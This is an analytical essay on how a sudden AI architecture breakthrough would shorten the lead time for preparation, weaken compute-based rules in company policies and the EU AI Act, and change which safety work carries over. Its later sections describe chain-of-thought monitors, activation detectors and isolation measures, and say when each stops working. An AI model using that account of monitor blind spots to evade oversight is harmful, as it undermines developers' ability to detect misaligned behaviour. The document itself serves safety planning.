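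OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". It is the only one of these company policies that explicitly mentions such a breakthrough. It also noted that mitigations such as stronger security need adequate lead time, and required safety drills at least once a year to practise for fast-moving emergencies.

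The 2025 version dropped the multiple and the mention of breakthroughs. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, including agents that OpenAI uses only internally and small updates that prove unexpectedly capable. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could now unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which is a good reason to stop relying on training compute. It also gave the drills lower priority, in favour of continuous testing by staff who try to break the safeguards, though a sudden jump is the kind of emergency a drill would rehearse. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

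Laws still set thresholds in raw compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and secure the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with the company's legal duties, depends on thresholds like this one, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

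A new architecture could make a model more capable without changing the FLOP count of its training run. With a 250× gain, a developer could match an older 10²⁵-FLOP model using 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is 0.4% of the legal threshold. The largest developers would still be covered because their runs are already far above the threshold, but regulators could not detect the improvement from their FLOP counts. Smaller developers could build systems as capable as the older model without any presumption applying to them. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold and change the threshold as algorithms improve, but the Commission can only use those powers once it knows about the improvement.

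| Rule | What sets it off | Effect of a 2.4-OOM jump |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4× effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | One assessment in place of about four |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The calendar, or a judgement that a model is much riskier or more capable | An analysis, if staff recognise the change |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2× effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | One evaluation in place of about eight |
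| OpenAI, 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold | An evaluation, if staff recognise the chance |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in training | None |

Some proposals would go further and limit training compute by treaty. Forethought discusses one with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal also recommends restricting research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. A sudden 2.4-OOM jump would weaken the ceiling as much as five years of progress at that rate. But if most large gains depend on scale, as the transformer's did, a new architecture would bring a smaller gain below the ceiling than above it, and a limit on compute alone would work better than the 3× figure implies.

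Forethought draws the opposite conclusion about plans that let compute grow while holding algorithms back. In the scenario *AI 2040*, for example, training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Runs that large would make a scale-dependent improvement so obvious that restrictions on research could hardly keep people from finding it.

### What might lengthen the warning

The calculation so far assumes that a jump takes effect as soon as somebody discovers a new method. In practice, a developer first has to test the method at increasing sizes, and those tests give warning of the jump.

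A design that only equals a transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP but has the slope advantage that transformers had over LSTMs would have a gain of 2.5× at 10²¹ FLOP, 6× at 10²², 36× at 10²⁴ and about 220× at 10²⁶. At 10²¹ it would look like one of the 2× improvements that leading developers occasionally find, but a second test at a larger size would show that the gain is growing. If the developer raised compute tenfold every three months, getting from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ would take 15 months, and staff would have good evidence of a breakthrough for most of that time. They would have much less time if the developer went straight from the second test to a full-sized run, which the largest companies have enough compute to do.

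Small tests can also understate or overstate how well a method will work at scale. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to work very badly below a certain scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Somebody who tried it only on small models might have dismissed the method behind reasoning models. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering training data helps small runs but stops helping with enough compute. A monitoring scheme that raised an alarm at every large gain in a small experiment would therefore produce false alarms and still miss some important changes.

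Slow adoption often adds nothing to the lead time. Suppose that researchers discover the 2.4-OOM method on the day of the warning and take a year to put it into a full-sized model. Steady growth covers 0.84 OOM in that year. The new method then covers 2.4 OOM, leaving 0.76 OOM, which takes another 0.9 years. The total is 1.9 years, the same as with immediate adoption, because the order of the gains does not matter as long as the method takes effect while more than 2.4 OOM remain.

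A delay in adoption helps far more when the jump is big enough to close the whole gap, because a year's delay then increases the lead time from zero to a year. In these worst cases, the time a company takes to turn a discovery into a working system may be the entire lead time, and safety staff can use it only if they learn of the discovery when the researchers do.

### Unreleased models and waiting periods

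People outside the company start preparing later, because a developer can train a model and use it internally for months without saying how it works. If the developer has 1.9 years of lead time and the public learns of the breakthrough six months after the developer does, outsiders have 1.4 years. The same delay would matter less in the smooth case, reducing 4.8 years to 4.3.

Anthropic's policy limits this delay for some models, but the 30 days for analysing a riskier internal model begin only when the company determines that the model meets the description, which may be well after training ends. The regular Risk Reports can be up to 30 days out of date when published. The policy also allows Anthropic to redact details of its training methods, and it forbids external reviewers from disclosing proprietary details such as a model's architecture. Outsiders might therefore learn that a model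 is much more dangerous without learning that a new architecture is the reason. If they knew the reason, they could better judge whether to expect further rapid gains and whether other developers could soon copy the result.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing improvements in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. In *Part 2*, published in November, he made a more specific proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version.

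At 0.84 OOM a year, 60 days corresponds to 0.14 OOM of progress and 90 days to 0.21. The 2.4-OOM jump removed 2.9 years. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, about an eighth of the time the jump removed, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

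That last assumption would not hold after an architectural breakthrough. The model in use would be 2.4 OOMs behind the one on hold, so the company would lose much more help than usual by keeping the new model out of AI research for 60 days. A waiting period is therefore probably more useful after a jump than in Gould and Bostock's smooth runs, but only for that one model. Sixty days would also be long enough to test the model, since the 2025 policy allowed about a month for a comprehensive assessment and OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra. Developing new safeguards for an unfamiliar kind of system is likely to take much longer than either.

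The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary commitment to wait 14 days hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days.

Estimates of how much time would be enough differ. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A single transformer-sized jump would take away more time than that, so if Amodei is right, whether a jump occurs could determine whether there is enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international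 agreement. If Lifland is right, even 4.8 years might be too short, and a jump would increase the shortfall.

### When to do the work

A forecast that allows for jumps in AI progress includes earlier arrival dates and, if a breakthrough might be necessary, later ones too. Safety researchers have to divide their effort between preparing for early and late arrival.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015) for giving early scenarios more weight than their probability alone would suggest. Only today's researchers can help if AI arrives early, whereas if it arrives late, many more people will have worked on the problem and an extra hour of work today will add little to the total. He concluded that the field might be underinvesting in scenarios where AI arrives soon, even if they were unlikely.

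Suppose the number of safety researchers grows 20% a year. They would then do about 20 times as much total work in 15 years as in three. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of total work, an extra hour is worth about 20 times as much when three years are left to prepare as when 15 are left. A 5% chance of having three years should then get about as much of today's effort as a 95% chance of having 15.

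In the jump model, the chance of arrival within three years was 3.7% with fixed jumps and 9.2% with Pareto-distributed ones, compared with zero in the smooth forecast. The 5% break-even point falls between the two jump-model figures, so the assumed distribution of jump sizes could change how a safety organisation should spend this year's budget, even though it barely moved the median date.

Because the result depends on the logarithm, the first hours of work are extremely valuable. But some projects produce nothing until they are finished. A five-year research programme of this kind is worth almost nothing if AI arrives in three years, however few people are working on the problem. The next table shows how often a programme that begins now would finish in time, using the earlier model with one 2.4-OOM jump per decade and 6 OOMs to go.

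| Forecast | Five-year programme | Ten-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth, no jumps | 100% | 0% |
| A jump helps but is not necessary | 61% | 0% |
| 35% chance that a jump is necessary | 61% | 13% |
| A jump is necessary | 61% | 37% |

Adding breakthroughs makes the five-year programme riskier in every version. The ten-year programme becomes worth considering only if current methods might lack something essential. A researcher who thinks language models will be enough has little reason to begin ten years of theory. A researcher who thinks a new paradigm is needed has a 37% chance of finishing before it arrives if breakthroughs come once a decade on average, and more time if they are rarer.

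In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described how the most useful kind of work changes as a danger approaches. Work done close to the danger is better targeted because people can see what they are dealing with. Earlier work is better for choosing a direction while it is still easy to change, building skills, and recruiting people who will do the later work. Uncertainty about architecture strengthens the case for leaving specific work until late, because detailed work on a system that nobody has invented is likely to target the wrong thing. But this advice depends on there being a recognisable late period, and a jump may leave only a year or two of it, or none.

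The early scenarios also come in two kinds, which call for different work. AI might arrive early because current methods keep improving quickly, as they did in 2026, or because of a new architecture, in which case some of the research on today's transformers would no longer apply. Cotton-Barratt's argument supports acting on early scenarios but gives no basis for choosing which kind to prepare for. Given the evidence from 2026, fast progress with current methods deserves most of the weight in the next few years. Work that would still apply after a change of architecture has the advantage of being useful in both cases.

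### Which safety work would carry over

Safety measures outside a model depend least on its architecture. OpenAI's response to Astra included stronger isolation for code that models write, tighter limits on internet access, fewer standing privileges for staff and software, and constant testing of these barriers. A developer could apply all of them to a system with any architecture. The same is true of Anthropic's plans to log every critical development activity and restrict insiders' access. A system with a new architecture might be better at breaking through such barriers, so developers would have to strengthen them, but they would not have to design them from scratch.

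Tests of behaviour should mostly carry over too. For example, a test of whether a system can exploit a software flaw works on anything that can use a computer. But the techniques for getting a system to show its full ability may not transfer. Testers have spent years learning how to prompt and fine-tune language models, and without similar skills for a new kind of system, they could underestimate it during the months when accurate results matter most.

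Monitoring a model's reasoning is more vulnerable to a change in architecture. OpenAI uses monitors that read Astra's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, whenever the model works as an agent. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists reasoning that people can faithfully read and interpret among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model. If a new architecture did its long reasoning in internal numerical states, these monitors would have no written reasoning to read. The safeguard does not strictly depend on the transformer, though, because a new architecture might still reason in text, and a developer could train a transformer to do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

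OpenAI has already added monitoring that does not rely on text. Simple detectors inspect Astra's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The general method could still work on a new architecture, since any neural network has internal activity to inspect, but developers would need new detectors because each is trained on a particular model's internal states. Researchers know roughly where to look in a new transformer, but they would have to work this out for an unfamiliar design.

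Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network produces its output, divides in the same way. Methods for finding meaningful patterns in a network's activity could apply to many designs, but detailed accounts of how attention moves information between tokens apply only to networks that use attention.

| Safety work | What it relies on | After a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, access limits, logs | Control over the surrounding computers | Carries over, but may need strengthening |
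| Tests of dangerous abilities | The system can attempt the task | Carries over, apart from techniques for drawing out full ability |
| Filters on requests and answers | Text going in and out | Carries over while people use the system through text |
| Training against deception or rule-breaking | Training that rewards or corrects behaviour | Depends on how developers train the new system |
| Detectors of internal activity | Known patterns in a particular network | The method may carry over, the detectors do not |
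| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Reasoning in readable text | Lost if the system reasons internally |
| Explanations of attention | The transformer's own mechanism | Lost if the new design does not use attention |

Rules about evidence are easier to carry over to a new architecture than rules about particular controls. Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists required controls for each future level of capability, because the company came to see such lists as too rigid. The policy instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. If a new architecture made a model's reasoning unreadable, any safety argument that relied on reading it would clearly fail and the developer would have to find another, whereas a checklist of controls might still be complete on paper. The weakness is that the developer decides what counts as a strong argument, at least until outside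 bodies have the authority to judge it.

A jump therefore shortens the lead time and also forces researchers to start some of their work over. If a team needed one of the remaining 1.9 years to rebuild its monitoring for the new architecture, it would have 0.9 years left to use it. Researchers could shorten the rebuild by testing their current methods in advance on networks other than transformers, including old ones such as LSTMs. These systems would be weak, but researchers would learn which tools fail and how long each takes to fix.
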